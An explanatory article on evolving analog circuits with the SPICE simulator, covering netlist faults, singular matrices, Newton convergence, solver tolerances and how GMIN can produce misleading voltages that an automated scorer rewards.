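# Netlists that break the simulator in evolved circuit design

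## How does a program evolve a circuit by simulating it?

Evolutionary circuit design uses automated trial and error to design electronic circuits. A program generates many candidate circuits, runs each one through a circuit simulator, scores the simulated behaviour against a target, and builds new candidates from those that scored well. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, mostly for analog circuits such as filters and amplifiers, where the exact voltage matters, not just whether it is high or low. People want to automate analog design because specialists still do much of it by hand.

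Nobody builds the candidate circuits and hardly anybody looks at them, so the simulated voltages are the only evidence that a circuit works. But engineers wrote simulators for circuits that people design. Many of the circuits that a program assembles at random have no solution, and others have one that depends partly on the simulator's numerical settings.

### Netlists and what SPICE computes from them

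A simulator reads a circuit as a netlist, a text list of the components, their values and the nodes they connect to. A node is a point where terminals join and share one voltage (some papers call it a net). The first example in ngspice's *Tutorial*, the introduction to a widely used open-source simulator, is a voltage divider, and its components take three lines:

```
V1 in 0 1
R1 in out 1k
R2 out 0 2k
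```

V1 is a 1-volt source between the node "in" and node 0, which is always ground. R1 is a 1,000-ohm resistor from "in" to "out", and R2 is a 2,000-ohm resistor from "out" to ground. The netlist specifies wiring only through shared node names, so R1 and R2 are connected because both their lines mention "out". *AnalogGenie* (2025), which describes a generator of analog circuits, contrasts such software-oriented lists with textbook schematics, which people can read. An evolutionary program can work with a list more easily. It can delete a line, change a number or swap one node name for another, and the result is usually still a well-formed netlist, although the circuit it describes may have no solution.

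ngspice belongs to the SPICE family of simulators, which began at Berkeley in the 1970s. These programs turn the netlist into equations. The currents that meet at a node have to sum to zero, so if v is the voltage at "out", the current arriving through R1 equals the current leaving through R2:

(1 − v) / 1000 = v / 2000

This gives v = 2/3, and ngspice prints 0.6666667 volts. A larger circuit gives a larger set of coupled equations, which the computer can solve in one pass if every part behaves like a resistor. Transistors and diodes do not, because the current through them is not proportional to the voltage. SPICE therefore starts from a guess, replaces the current-voltage curve of each such part with a straight line that fits it near the guess, solves the resulting linear equations, and repeats from the new answer until successive answers agree closely enough.

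Most work on evolved circuits uses three analyses. The DC analysis finds the operating point, which is the set of steady voltages and currents with capacitors treated as open gaps and inductors as plain wire. A DC sweep repeats this for a series of input voltages. The AC analysis starts from the operating point, treats every component as linear around it, and computes the response to a small sine wave at each frequency in a list. Filter designers need this response. The transient analysis follows the voltages through time in small steps, normally starting from the operating point. In the tutorial's example, it tracks a network of resistors and capacitors for 50 milliseconds as it responds to a sudden 5-volt step.

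Since the AC and transient analyses both normally begin with the DC operating point, a circuit for which SPICE cannot find one usually yields no results. A small flaw can cause this failure. The ngspice tutorial also builds a one-transistor amplifier whose output passes through a capacitor, and it adds a 100,000-ohm resistor from the output to ground because, it explains, ngspice will not accept a capacitor without a DC connection at each terminal. The capacitor is an open circuit at DC, so without the resistor nothing would fix the voltage of the output node. A random edit can remove this resistor, which an engineer would include out of habit.

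### The evolutionary loop

Gençer, Uhlich and colleagues (2026), in *SPECS*, give a recent example of the whole procedure. Their program evolves circuits of transistors and resistors that compute simple functions, for instance an output voltage equal to the square of the input voltage. It maintains a population of 400 candidates. For the squaring task ngspice simulates each of them while the input rises from −250 to +250 millivolts, and the program compares the output with the target at 21 points. The comparison produces a single number, the fitness:

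fitness = 1 − Σ wᵢ · |Vᵢ − targetᵢ|

Here Vᵢ is the simulated voltage at point i. The weight wᵢ is 1 where the error is at most 5% of the largest target value, and 10 elsewhere. A perfect circuit scores 1. The largest target for squaring is 0.0625 volts, so the tolerance is about 3 millivolts.

To select parents, the program then sorts the population into groups of similar circuits and lets only the top quarter of each group reproduce, favouring those with better ranks. In crossover, the child takes its connections from the fitter of two parents, and each component the parents share takes its value from either one at random. Mutation may randomly add or delete a component, split a node in two, move one pin to another node, or alter a value. At least the best circuit of each group passes into the next generation unchanged. ngspice simulates the new population, and the cycle repeats until the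 program has used its budget of one or three million simulations, which at 400 per generation is roughly 2,500 or 7,500 generations.

Apart from some wiring rules, this loop encodes no electronics, and it selects circuits by fitness alone. The best circuit that Gençer and colleagues evolved for the cubing task has a mean error of 0.02 millivolts, so late in a run a difference of microvolts can decide whether a candidate is selected.

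### Searching for values and searching for connections

Koza, Bennett and colleagues, in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, divide circuit design into two parts: the topology, which is the number and types of components and all the connections between them, and the sizing, which is the value of each component. A program can search for the sizing alone, using an existing topology, or for both together. Gençer and colleagues report substantial progress on sizing but describe the choice of topology as still largely open.

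In *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD*, McConaghy and Gielen list the precautions built into a circuit drawn by a designer. The designer has planned an operating region for every transistor and avoided regions where the simulator's transistor models are known to be poor. The topology is also typically a variant of an older one that has been manufactured and tested many times. Much of this protection remains when a program changes only the component values. Keeping the topology fixed also helps the solver, since a resistor that links a node to ground still links it whatever its resistance.

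Most of the circuits that a search over connections could try do nothing useful. With ten two-terminal components and eight nodes, each of the twenty pins can go to any node, which gives 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible wirings, though many are the same circuit with different labels. In many of them, a component has both ends on the same node, or part of the circuit is disconnected from the rest. Evolution keeps whatever scores well, so a component that does nothing can stay in indefinitely unless the score takes size or tidiness into account. *SPICEMixer* (2025), which presents a program that applies crossover and mutation directly to the lines of a netlist, reports that its circuits accumulate redundant lines, often parallel transistors that act as one larger transistor. One circuit that Koza and colleagues evolved to compute a square root contains 36 transistors, two diodes and 12 resistors.

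Some results look conventional, though. Many of the same group's runs on a lowpass filter, a circuit that passes low frequencies and blocks high ones, ended in arrangements that filter designers have used for decades. Strange circuits appear as much during a search as at its end, and the simulator has to handle every circuit the search tries.

John Koza's runs of the 1990s are the best-known searches of this kind. They used genetic programming, in which the evolving candidates are small computer programs. Each run began with an embryonic circuit consisting of an input source, a source resistor, a load resistor, a point for measuring the output, and one or more "modifiable wires" between them. The evolved program was a tree of instructions that grew this embryo into a full circuit. One instruction turned a wire into a resistor, another duplicated a component in series or in parallel, others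 connected a point to ground or to a power supply, and another ended growth at that spot. When the program finished, the system wrote out a netlist and passed it to SPICE. For the lowpass filter, SPICE computed the output at 101 frequencies between 1 and 100,000 hertz. The score added up the deviations from 1 volt in the passband and from 0 volts in the stopband, with unacceptable deviations counting tenfold. Koza and colleagues used a population of 640,000 candidates for every problem, spread evenly over 64 processors.

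One of their successful filters appeared in generation 32, after the run had gone through some 21 million candidates (fewer if unchanged copies count only once). A person looking at one circuit per second, day and night, would need eight months to see them all, and in runs like this people look at little besides the few winners. The amplifier in the same work took until generation 109, or about 70 million candidates. Several years later, McConaghy and Gielen put a typical run on the harder problems at 100 million designs.

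Koza and colleagues report that SPICE could not simulate a large majority of the random circuits in the first generation, which at their population size means more than 320,000 circuits. After a few generations, SPICE could simulate most candidates. The program needs an automatic rule for scoring the circuits that fail. If the rule gives them poor scores, the population will soon fill with circuits for which SPICE returns numbers, but the loop does not select for whether those numbers are right.

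### Three kinds of trouble

A degenerate netlist has a fault in its structure. *cktFormer*, a 2026 paper on generating circuits with a neural network, uses a typical checklist, under which a netlist is valid if it forms a single connected circuit, includes a power source with correctly connected ports, and has no short circuits or floating components. Structural faults can leave SPICE with equations that have no solution or infinitely many. A program can find many of these faults by inspecting the connections before simulation, but which ones it finds depends on the definitions it uses. Gençer and colleagues define an internal node as floating if fewer than two pins attach to it. A node that joins only two capacitors would pass that test but lack the DC connection that ngspice requires. This doesn't affect their own circuits, which contain no capacitors, but the rule would miss such nodes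 if it were used to evolve filters.

A simulation can fail to converge even when nothing is wrong with the circuit. The equations may have a solution, but the solver's repeated guesses do not settle on it within the permitted number of steps. The same netlist may converge with a different starting guess or different solver settings. A program that discards every candidate that fails to converge will therefore lose some sound circuits, and finding out how many would take a lot of extra computation.

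Both of these tend to produce an error message or a missing result. With a numerically fragile circuit, SPICE finishes normally and returns a plausible voltage, but that voltage would change materially under other solver settings or in another simulator. For example, an output node might sit between two switched-off transistors and connect to nothing else. Tiny leakage currents would set its voltage in a real circuit, but in the simulation part of the answer can come from GMIN, a very small conductance that SPICE adds across semiconductor junctions to help the solution converge.

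This third case is the most dangerous for an automatic scorer, partly because nothing triggers a penalty and partly because a candidate becomes a parent if an error raises its score enough. Most numerical errors presumably lower the score, and those candidates drop out. Suppose one candidate in a million gets an excellent score by numerical accident. An engineer who simulates twenty circuits a day would probably never see one in a career, but a run of 21 million candidates would produce about 21 and rank them near the top.

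Whether evolution can build on a false score depends on what causes it. If the score depends on an exact coincidence of values, most mutations will destroy it, and the search can copy the candidate but not improve it. If it depends on a more robust feature, such as a node whose voltage is set only by GMIN, the offspring can inherit that feature along with the wiring. McConaghy and Gielen call a design a "cheat" when it performs well in simulation but turns out to be useless on inspection. They expect more cheats from a search over topologies than from sizing, because the space is much larger. They also list convergence among the reasons SPICE results can mislead, but their example of a cheat is a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors, which is a manufacturing problem rather than a numerical one.

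The kinds also overlap. A node whose voltage nothing in the netlist determines belongs to the first kind, but if the simulator or a repair program adds a conductance to make the equations solvable, the node can move into the third.

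## Which circuits give the simulator equations it cannot solve?

SPICE programs turn a netlist into equations by a fixed method called modified nodal analysis, and most structural faults are easy to recognise once the equations are written out. *The modified nodal approach to network analysis* (Ho, Ruehli and Brennan, 1975) proposed the method as an improvement on plain nodal analysis, which handles voltage sources badly. Plain nodal analysis treats only the node voltages as unknowns and computes every current from them. This works for a resistor, whose current follows from the voltages at its two ends. The current through an ideal voltage source can't be computed this way, because the source holds the same voltage whatever current flows through it. The modified method therefore makes the current through each voltage source an extra unknown and adds an equation that states the source's voltage.

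### The equations of a working circuit

In the voltage divider from the ngspice tutorial (V1 = 1 volt, R1 = 1,000 ohms, R2 = 2,000 ohms), ground counts as 0 volts and gets no equation. That leaves three unknowns: the voltages v_in and v_out, and the current i through V1. With currents in milliamperes and resistances in thousands of ohms, the equations are:

- At "in", the currents leaving through R1 and V1 add up to zero: (v_in − v_out)/1 + i = 0.
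- At "out", the currents leaving through R1 and R2 add up to zero: (v_out − v_in)/1 + v_out/2 = 0.
- V1 fixes its own voltage: v_in = 1.

The matrix is the table of numbers that multiply the unknowns, with one row per equation:

```
               v_in   v_out     i
node in          1     -1       1    =  0
node out        -1      1.5     0    =  0
source V1        1      0       0    =  1
```

The last row gives v_in = 1, the middle row then gives v_out = 2/3 as before, and the first row gives i = −1/3 milliampere. SPICE counts the current through a source as positive when it enters at the positive terminal, so a source that delivers power has a negative current.

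A computer solves a larger matrix equation by elimination, subtracting multiples of one row from the others until it can read off the unknowns one at a time. Each step divides by a matrix entry called the pivot, which must not be zero. If one row is a combination of others, elimination turns it into a row of zeros, no pivot remains for one of the unknowns, and the matrix is singular. If the right side of that row is also zero, the row becomes 0 = 0 and there are infinitely many solutions. Otherwise it becomes something like 0 = 2, and there is no solution. Elimination fails in both cases because singularity depends only on the left side.

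### A node that only capacitors touch

Suppose a mutation replaces R1 with a 2-microfarad capacitor and R2 with a 1-microfarad capacitor. Neither conducts at DC, so neither contributes anything to the matrix:

```
               v_in   v_out     i
node in          0      0       1    =  0
node out         0      0       0    =  0
source V1        1      0       0    =  1
```

The row for "out" and the column for v_out are all zeros, so any voltage at "out" satisfies the equations. This is a floating node in the strict sense. Its voltage depends on the initial charge between the two ideal capacitors, which the netlist does not give.

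At any frequency above zero, the two capacitors still divide the input as the resistors did, so v_out is two-thirds of v_in. SPICE may never compute this AC response, because it normally computes the operating point first. Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) use two capacitors in series as an example of this fault in the *Ngspice User's Manual*. They write that the "ill-conditioned or nearly singular matrix" stops the simulation from completing, and they recommend an option that connects a very large resistor from every analog node to ground. For circuits made only of linear components, ngspice also has a NOOPAC option, which skips the operating point before an AC analysis. A program that evolves passive filters could use it to score the capacitive divider correctly without changing the netlist.

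Field-effect transistors and current sources can also leave a row empty. In simple models of field-effect transistors, the gate passes no steady current, so a node that joins only gates has the same zero row. A current source's current does not depend on the voltages, so it appears only on the right side of the equation. If one current source pushes 2 milliamperes into a node and a second source, the only other component there, draws 1 milliampere out, the row is 0 = 1 because the extra milliampere has no path out of the node. If both sources carry 2 milliamperes, the row is 0 = 0 and the node's voltage is undetermined.

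### Two voltage sources in parallel

Now connect a 5-volt source V1 and a 3-volt source V2 to the same node, called "a", with a 1,000-ohm resistor from there to ground. Each source has its own current and its own row:

```
               v_a     i1      i2
node a           1      1       1    =  0
source V1        1      0       0    =  5
source V2        1      0       0    =  3
```

The equations for the two voltage sources have the same left-hand side, but one sets the node to 5 volts and the other to 3 volts. Subtracting one from the other gives 0 = 2, so there is no solution.

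With both sources at 5 volts, the equations no longer contradict each other, but the matrix is the same and still singular. The node voltage is 5 volts and the resistor draws 5 milliamperes, so i1 + i2 = −5 mA, but the equations don't determine how the sources share that current. One source could supply all of it, each could supply half, or V1 could deliver a million amperes and V2 absorb all but 5 milliamperes of it. If the score uses only the voltage at "a", these solutions would all earn the same score, but the solver still cannot determine a unique solution.

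Real sources settle the matter with their internal resistance. Adding some to the netlist is also the obvious repair, and it shows why an evolutionary program needs more than solvable equations. Put a 1-milliohm resistor between the 5-volt source at "a" and the 3-volt source at "b" (leaving out the 1,000-ohm load, and with currents now in amperes):

```
               v_a     v_b     i1      i2
node a        1000   -1000      1       0    =  0
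node b       -1000    1000      0       1    =  0
source V1        1       0      0       0    =  5
source V2        0       1      0       0    =  3
```

With a 0.001-ohm resistor between a 5-volt source and a 3-volt source, no row of the circuit's matrix is a combination of the others, so the equations have a unique solution. The current is (5 − 3)/0.001 = 2,000 amperes. The 5-volt source delivers 10 kilowatts, of which 6 go into the 3-volt source and 4 into the resistor. This is a routine result in SPICE, because its equations do not limit current. A score based only on the output voltage does not reflect the 10 kilowatts.

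The *SPICE Version 2G6 User's Guide*, by Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues, is the manual for Berkeley's simulator of the early 1980s, and it forbids resistors of zero ohms. Current ngspice replaces the zero with 10⁻¹² ohms. A resistor of that value between the same two sources would allow 2 trillion amperes.

### Inductors count as voltage sources at DC

Inductors cause the same fault less visibly, because a netlist can contain a loop of them and no parallel sources. At DC an inductor is a plain wire, which is the same thing as a voltage source of 0 volts, and SPICE gives it a current unknown and a row of its own. All About Circuits' *SPICE Quirks*, a textbook chapter on the same 1980s version of SPICE, lists a 12-volt source with a 150-millihenry inductor across it among the circuits that make the program abort:

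```
                 v      i_V     i_L
node 1           0      1       1    =  0
source V1        1      0       0    = 12
inductor L1      1      0       0    =  0
```

The node has to be at 12 volts because of the source and at 0 volts because of the inductor. Physically, the current through an ideal 150-millihenry inductor with 12 volts across it rises by 80 amperes every second without limit, so there is no steady state for the DC analysis to find.

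The same inductor again does not affect the AC response of the rest of the circuit. At 1,000 hertz it draws about 1 milliampere per volt from the source, but an ideal source holds its voltage whatever the current. Vogt and colleagues suggest NOOPAC here too or, where the circuit contains transistors and the operating point matters, a resistance of about 0.1 milliohm in series with the inductor. With the 12-volt source, the inductor then carries 120,000 amperes at the operating point. A test source for a filter usually has a DC value of zero, so no DC current flows through the added resistance. A resistor in series with the input, like the one in Koza's embryonic circuits, keeps evolved inductors from lying directly across the source, but it does not prevent them from forming loops with one another.

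How ngspice behaves with such a loop is on record in a bug report. Minyard (2025), in *Getting "Warning: singular matrix"*, had built a 45-megahertz filter from inductors and capacitors, and ngspice 44.2 warned of a singular matrix and named one inductor's current as the place to look. The first author of the manual, Holger Vogt, cut the problem down to three inductors in a ring: L1 from node 1 to ground, L2 from node 1 to node 2, and L3 from node 2 to ground. He wrote that SPICE cannot find the operating point of this circuit and that he did not know the reason. The matrix supplies one:

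```
                v1      v2      i1      i2      i3
node 1           0       0       1       1       0    =  0
node 2           0       0       0      -1       1    =  0
inductor L1      1       0       0       0       0    =  0
inductor L2      1      -1       0       0       0    =  0
inductor L3      0       1       0       0       0    =  0
```

The row for L2 equals the row for L1 minus the row for L3. Both voltages are zero, but a current of any size can circulate around the ring because nothing in it has resistance. Vogt found that adding 1 milliohm in series with each inductor fixes the fault. The added resistance puts a small number in the current column of each inductor's row, which makes the rows independent.

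ngspice's behavior after the warning matters more for an automatic scorer. It tried its fallback methods, which include adding small conductances and raising the sources gradually from zero. Conductances between nodes change only the node rows, and raising the sources changes only the right-hand column, so neither could remove the dependence among the inductor rows. The log shows that both methods failed. ngspice then simulated the circuit over a short period of time, used the end state as the operating point, logged success, and returned 50,000 rows of AC results.

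Marcel Hendrix, commenting on the bug report, suggested that the solution probably comes from numerical inaccuracies in the solver that act like losses in the circuit. A simpler explanation may be that simulating through time adds a term that acts like a series resistance. Over a time step of length h, the voltage across an inductor is roughly L/h times the change in its current, so each inductor's row in the matrix contains an entry of about −L/h in its current column. Under either explanation, the operating point depends partly on the solution method. Minyard's filter was linear, and the AC response of a linear circuit does not depend on the operating point, so those 50,000 rows were probably sound. In a circuit with transistors, the operating point determines how strongly each one amplifies, so an arbitrary current could change the answer.

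Simulators respond differently to the same fault. SPICE 2G6 aborted on inductor loops, but ngspice 44.2 printed warnings and returned numbers. Multisim Live's *Singular matrix*, a help page for a browser-based simulator, describes checks that normally find parallel sources, parallel inductors and floating nodes before the simulation starts. An evolutionary program that rejects a candidate only when the simulator returns no numbers would have accepted Minyard's circuit. To detect the fault, it would have to read the log or inspect the netlist.

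### A part with no link to ground

Take a 3-volt source V1 and a 1,000-ohm resistor, both connected between nodes x and y, and suppose neither node has any connection to ground:

```
               v_x     v_y      i
node x           1     -1       1    =  0
node y          -1      1      -1    =  0
source V1        1     -1       0    =  3
```

No row is zero in this circuit. Each node has two connections, and a steady 3 milliamperes flows around the loop. But the two node rows add up to zero, so one of them is redundant. The equations fix the difference v_x − v_y at 3 volts but don't determine either voltage, so 3 and 0 volts satisfy them, as do 1,003 and 1,000.

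A program that looks for nodes with too few pins would accept this netlist. *cktFormer*'s checklist includes a test that the whole netlist forms one connected circuit, but that test misses a common version of the fault, in which a capacitor links the isolated part to the rest. The capacitor counts as a connection in the drawing but carries no current at DC. A reliable test has to start from ground and follow only components that can carry a steady current.

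Rounding can turn a pivot that should be zero into a tiny nonzero number. Resistances such as 3,000 and 7,000 ohms have conductances that are not exact in binary, so elimination may leave a pivot of about 10⁻¹⁹ instead of zero. Dividing by it would produce a voltage made of rounding errors. ngspice therefore rejects pivots below a threshold called PIVTOL, which is 10⁻¹³ by default. A resistor of 1 trillion ohms to ground contributes 10⁻¹², ten times the threshold. The textbook chapter repairs a pair of series capacitors with 9 trillion ohms, which would contribute only about 11% more than ngspice's default threshold.

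### Loops and cut-sets

Each of these faults is either a loop made only of components that fix a voltage, or a cut-set (a set of components whose removal splits the circuit in two) made only of components whose current does not depend on voltage. *Generalized Circuit Elements* (2019), a mathematical paper on circuit equations, calls loops of voltage sources and cut-sets of current sources "electrically forbidden" and states both conditions in terms of the incidence matrix, which has a row for each node except ground and a column for each component, with +1 and −1 marking the component's two ends. A circuit has no loop of voltage sources exactly when the voltage-source columns are independent, and no cut-set of current sources exactly when the rows remain independent after the current-source columns are removed. *A topological decoupling of modified nodal analysis including controlled sources*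 (2026) likewise assumes a connected circuit with no such loops or cut-sets.

Those papers deal with circuits that change over time, and their rules allow the capacitive divider and the ring of inductors. The SPICE rules are stricter because the simulation normally starts at DC, where inductors are treated like voltage sources and capacitors like current sources. Vladimirescu and colleagues therefore forbid loops of "voltage sources and/or inductors" and cut-sets of "current sources and/or capacitors", and the 2026 ngspice manual repeats the rule in nearly the same words. Both manuals also require every node to have a DC path to ground. In a connected circuit, this is equivalent to the cut-set rule, because every node must stay connected to ground when the capacitors and current sources are removed.

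The grouping changes again when a transient simulation starts from given capacitor voltages instead of an operating point. *Avoiding Inconsistent Circuits*, from the documentation for a commercial Ansys simulator, explains that a charged capacitor then acts as a voltage source in the first instant. Closing a switch that puts it in a loop with other voltage sources would require an infinite current. A netlist can therefore pass one analysis and fail another.

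A program can check for both conditions at DC without solving any equations. It starts with only the circuit's nodes and adds the voltage sources and inductors one by one. If any of them joins two nodes that already have a path between them, the netlist contains a forbidden loop. The program then adds the resistors and the other components that conduct at DC, and any node that still has no path to ground is floating.

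Faults like these are common in random wiring. If the pins of ten components land at random on eight nodes, as in the earlier count, a given voltage source has both terminals on the same node one time in eight. The node's voltage then cancels against itself, leaving only zeros on the left of the source's row, so for a 5-volt source the equation becomes 0 = 5. If the source spans two nodes, a given inductor is connected directly across it one time in 32.

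### Loose ends and harmless shorts

Some netlists that look just as bad have equations the simulator can solve. If a 1,000-ohm resistor connects "out" in the voltage divider to a new node, x, that nothing else touches, the row for x is v_x − v_out = 0. No current flows through the resistor, so x has the same voltage as "out". Both manuals nevertheless require at least two connections at nearly every node, and *SPICE Quirks* reports that SPICE refused to analyse even a voltage source with nothing attached across it. Both circuits have solvable equations, so a simulator that relies on the matrix alone would probably accept them. It could not solve the equations if the loose component at x were a capacitor, which leaves a zero row, or a current source, which leaves a contradiction.

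Shorts need the same care. If a mutation renames "out" to "in", so that the output is wired straight to the input, R1 has both ends on one node and drops out of the equations:

```
               v_in     i
node in          0.5    1    =  0
source V1        1      0    =  1
```

When a divider's output is wired to its input, the solution is 1 volt at the output and half a milliampere from the source. The circuit is useless as a divider, but the answer is correct, and no solver setting will change it. A short causes a mathematical fault only when it closes a loop of voltage sources or inductors, for instance by joining both terminals of a supply. Program authors who reject all "short circuits" may be excluding solvable but useless circuits along with those that have a mathematical fault. If an output wired to its input earns a good score, the scoring is flawed, since a designer who wanted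 a divider should have set a target that a wire cannot meet.

### Matrices that are singular because of their values

Component values alone can make the matrix singular, so inspecting the connections does not catch every case. ngspice accepts negative resistances, though its manual advises against them, and a node with 1,000 ohms and −1,000 ohms to ground has the matrix entry 1/1,000 − 1/1,000 = 0. With −1,001 ohms instead, the same wiring would not give a singular matrix. *A topological decoupling of modified nodal analysis including controlled sources* rules out such cancellations by requiring resistors to behave like positive resistances, and it adds further conditions for controlled sources, whose output depends on a voltage or current elsewhere in the circuit.

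Very small resistances can produce a singular matrix out of a sound circuit. Let 10 microamperes flow into node a, through a resistor of zero ohms to node b, and from there through 100,000 ohms to ground. Both nodes should be at 1 volt. ngspice sets the zero to 10⁻¹² ohms, which is a conductance of 10¹², and in amperes and ohms the equations become:

```
               v_a       v_b
node a        10^12    -10^12              =  10^-5
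node b       -10^12     10^12 + 10^-5      =  0
```

The exact solution is still 1 volt, but double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so near 10¹² neighbouring numbers are about 0.0001 apart. The 10⁻⁵ that represents the path to ground is lost to rounding. The second row then becomes the exact negative of the first, which makes the stored matrix singular.

Advice on small resistors differs. *SPICE Quirks* recommends breaking inductor loops with 10⁻¹² ohms so that the repair does not disturb the circuit. *Circuit Rules*, part of the documentation for the commercial SPICE program SIMetrix, recommends using the part's real resistance, such as that of an inductor's winding, and warns that unrealistically small values can cause convergence problems. Vogt and colleagues suggest replacing resistors of a milliohm or less with a controlled voltage source. The component then has its own row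 in the matrix, where its resistance appears as a small number instead of as a huge conductance in the node rows.

Transistors and diodes can also give SPICE equations it cannot solve, because their matrix entries change with each guess it makes at the solution. According to SIMetrix, a guess with very high voltages or currents can make the matrix appear singular at the computer's limited precision, even though nothing is wrong with the circuit.

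## Why can a solvable circuit fail to converge, or give an answer that depends on the settings?

A netlist that passes every structural check can still cause simulation problems if it contains diodes or transistors. SPICE solves such circuits by repeated guessing, using Newton's method, which Roychowdhury and Melville (2006) describe as the long-standing mainstay of circuit simulation.

### Newton's method on one diode

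Take a 5-volt source, a 1,000-ohm resistor and a diode in series, with the far end of the diode at ground. The only voltage to find is v, the voltage across the diode. In SPICE's basic model the diode current rises exponentially with v:

I = 10⁻¹⁴ · (e^(v/0.02585) − 1) amperes

The factor 10⁻¹⁴ is a typical leakage current, and 0.02585 volts is the thermal voltage at 27 °C. The same current has to flow through the resistor, where it equals (5 − v)/1000. Setting the two expressions for the current equal gives an equation that ordinary algebra can't solve for v.

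Newton's method replaces the diode's curve with its tangent at the current guess. Electrically, as the online tutorial *Newton-Raphson Method* points out, the tangent is a conductance in parallel with a current source, so it fits into the same kind of matrix as any linear circuit. At a guess of 0.7 volts the diode would carry 5.76 milliamperes, and its curve rises there by 222.8 milliamperes per volt. With currents in milliamperes, the equation to solve is:

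5 − v = 5.76 + 222.8 · (v − 0.7)

This gives v = 0.6935 volts, which becomes the next guess:

| Iteration | Guess (mV) | Diode current at the guess (mA) | Resistor current at the guess (mA) | New answer (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700.00 | 5.760 | 4.300 | 693.48 |
| 2 | 693.48 | 4.475 | 4.307 | 692.51 |
| 3 | 692.51 | 4.311 | 4.307 | 692.49 |

The error falls from 7.5 millivolts to 1 millivolt after the first iteration, 0.02 millivolts after the second, and about 7 nanovolts after the third. Kundert's *DC Analysis*, a chapter of his textbook on SPICE and the commercial simulator Spectre, explains that once the guess is close, each error is roughly proportional to the square of the previous one.

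If the first guess is 0 volts instead, the diode's curve is almost flat there, so the tangent approximates the diode as an open circuit and the next guess is the full 5 volts. At 5 volts the formula gives a diode current of 10⁷⁰ amperes. The curve is so steep there that each iteration lowers v by only 25.85 millivolts, and getting down to 0.69 volts takes about 170 iterations. By default, ngspice allows 100 iterations for an operating point, a limit called ITL1. Plain Newton's method would have reached only 2.44 volts by then and would report a failure, although the circuit is sound and has exactly one solution.

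SPICE programs avoid this failure by limiting how far a junction's voltage may move in one iteration. They also start each junction at a small forward voltage, which according to SIMetrix's *DC Operating Point Algorithms* is only slightly better than an educated guess. These measures are enough for a circuit with one diode, but in a circuit with thirty transistors, a bad guess at one node also spoils the tangents of every transistor connected to it.

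Curves that flatten at both ends cause a different problem: whether Newton's method converges can depend on the first guess. In a differential pair, the two-transistor input stage of many amplifiers, the difference between the two output currents follows an S-shaped curve, steep near zero input and almost flat beyond about 100 millivolts on either side. If the solution is at zero, plain Newton's method starting from 52 millivolts goes to −43, 23 and −3 millivolts, then converges. Starting from 62 millivolts, it goes to −79, 196 and about −24,900 millivolts, and diverges.

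Kundert says convergence is guaranteed if the equations are smooth, the solution is isolated from any others, and the first guess is close enough to the solution. He adds that circuit simulation guarantees none of these conditions.

### The stopping test limits the last step

Newton's method never finishes on its own, so the simulator needs a rule for stopping. In the ngspice manual, Vogt and colleagues give this test for each node voltage:

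|v_new − v_old| ≤ RELTOL · max(|v_new|, |v_old|) + VNTOL

By default, the relative tolerance, RELTOL, is 0.001 and the absolute floor, VNTOL, is 1 microvolt. The floor matters near zero volts, where a purely relative test could require more precision than the computer's arithmetic has. A similar test for the currents through diodes and transistors uses the same RELTOL and a floor of 1 picoampere, called ABSTOL.

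For a node at 250 millivolts, the limit is 0.001 × 250 + 0.001 = 0.251 millivolts. ngspice can therefore accept an answer that differs from the previous one by a quarter of a millivolt. The limit applies to the last step, not to the distance from the true solution, which the simulator can't measure.

The true error is usually far smaller than the last step. In the diode circuit, the limit is 0.69 millivolts. The second iteration moves the answer by 0.97 millivolts, so ngspice continues. The third moves it by 0.02 millivolts, which passes, and the remaining error is about a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

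The same test gives much less protection when the method converges slowly. Suppose each iteration covers only 1% of the remaining distance. At 250 millivolts, a step of 0.25 millivolts then passes the test with almost 25 millivolts still to go, an error of 10%. Kundert calls this false convergence. He blames it on how most simulators descended from SPICE test for convergence: they compare one iteration with the next but never check whether the currents at each node add up to zero. Spectre checks both. The slow convergence may come from a faulty transistor model, whose tangent does not match its curve.

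Kundert also writes that results are rarely inaccurate once a simulator has converged, and there is little reason to doubt this for the circuits his readers draw. The tolerance matters more in an evolutionary program, because a difference of microvolts can decide which candidates it selects. At the largest target voltage in Gençer and colleagues' squaring task, the default stopping test accepts a last step of up to 64 microvolts, about three times the mean error of their best cubing circuit. If those candidates converge as quickly as the diode did, the solver's error is negligible at this scale, but the test does not guarantee an error that small.

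Kundert warns in *Simulator Options*, an appendix to the same book, that a RELTOL of 0.1% "in no way implies" an accuracy of 0.1%. Tightening it reduces the error, but an ABSTOL or VNTOL that is too tight can keep the simulator from converging. The usual advice for a circuit that won't converge is therefore to loosen the tolerances. Multisim's help page suggests raising ABSTOL to 10⁻⁸ amperes, 10,000 times the default, on the grounds that many designs don't need the default precision. A designer can judge whether that is true of a particular amplifier, but nobody makes that judgment when a program applies the looser setting to every candidate.

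With RELTOL loosened to 1%, the top of the range that Kundert calls typical, the voltage test can accept a wrong answer. In the diode circuit with the bad first guess, plain Newton's method goes to 5 volts and then to 4.974 volts. That 26-millivolt step is below the new 50-millivolt limit, so the voltage test passes even though the answer is off by more than 4 volts. Only the current test would keep the iteration going.

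### GMIN and the stepping methods

GMIN, the small conductance that SPICE adds across each junction, keeps a node from floating when the diodes or transistors around it are off. Its default value of 10⁻¹² siemens is equivalent to a trillion-ohm resistor, and in most circuits its effect is too small to measure.

GMIN matters where nothing else conducts. If 1 picoampere flows into a node whose only path to ground is GMIN, the node's voltage is 10⁻¹² / 10⁻¹² = 1 volt. If GMIN is ten times smaller, the voltage is 10 volts. Both results satisfy the simulator's equations, and an automatic scorer would receive an ordinary steady voltage in either case.

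The dependence isn't always so obvious. Put two diodes in series between a 5-volt supply and ground, both facing backwards so that neither conducts, and read the voltage between them. Let the upper diode have a leakage constant of 10⁻¹⁴ amperes and the lower one 10⁻¹³. By the diode formula alone, the lower diode can carry the upper one's leakage with hardly any voltage across it, so the middle node sits at 2.7 millivolts. With GMIN across each diode, the two conductances act as a voltage divider and swamp the leakage:

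| GMIN (siemens) | Voltage at the middle node |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² (default) | 2.46 V |
| 10⁻¹³ | 2.05 V |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | about 0.023 V |
| 0 | 0.0027 V |

Cutting GMIN tenfold changes the reading by only a sixth, even though the reading is almost entirely due to GMIN. If the two diodes were identical, the node would sit at 2.5 volts for every value of GMIN, so varying GMIN would not reveal the problem.

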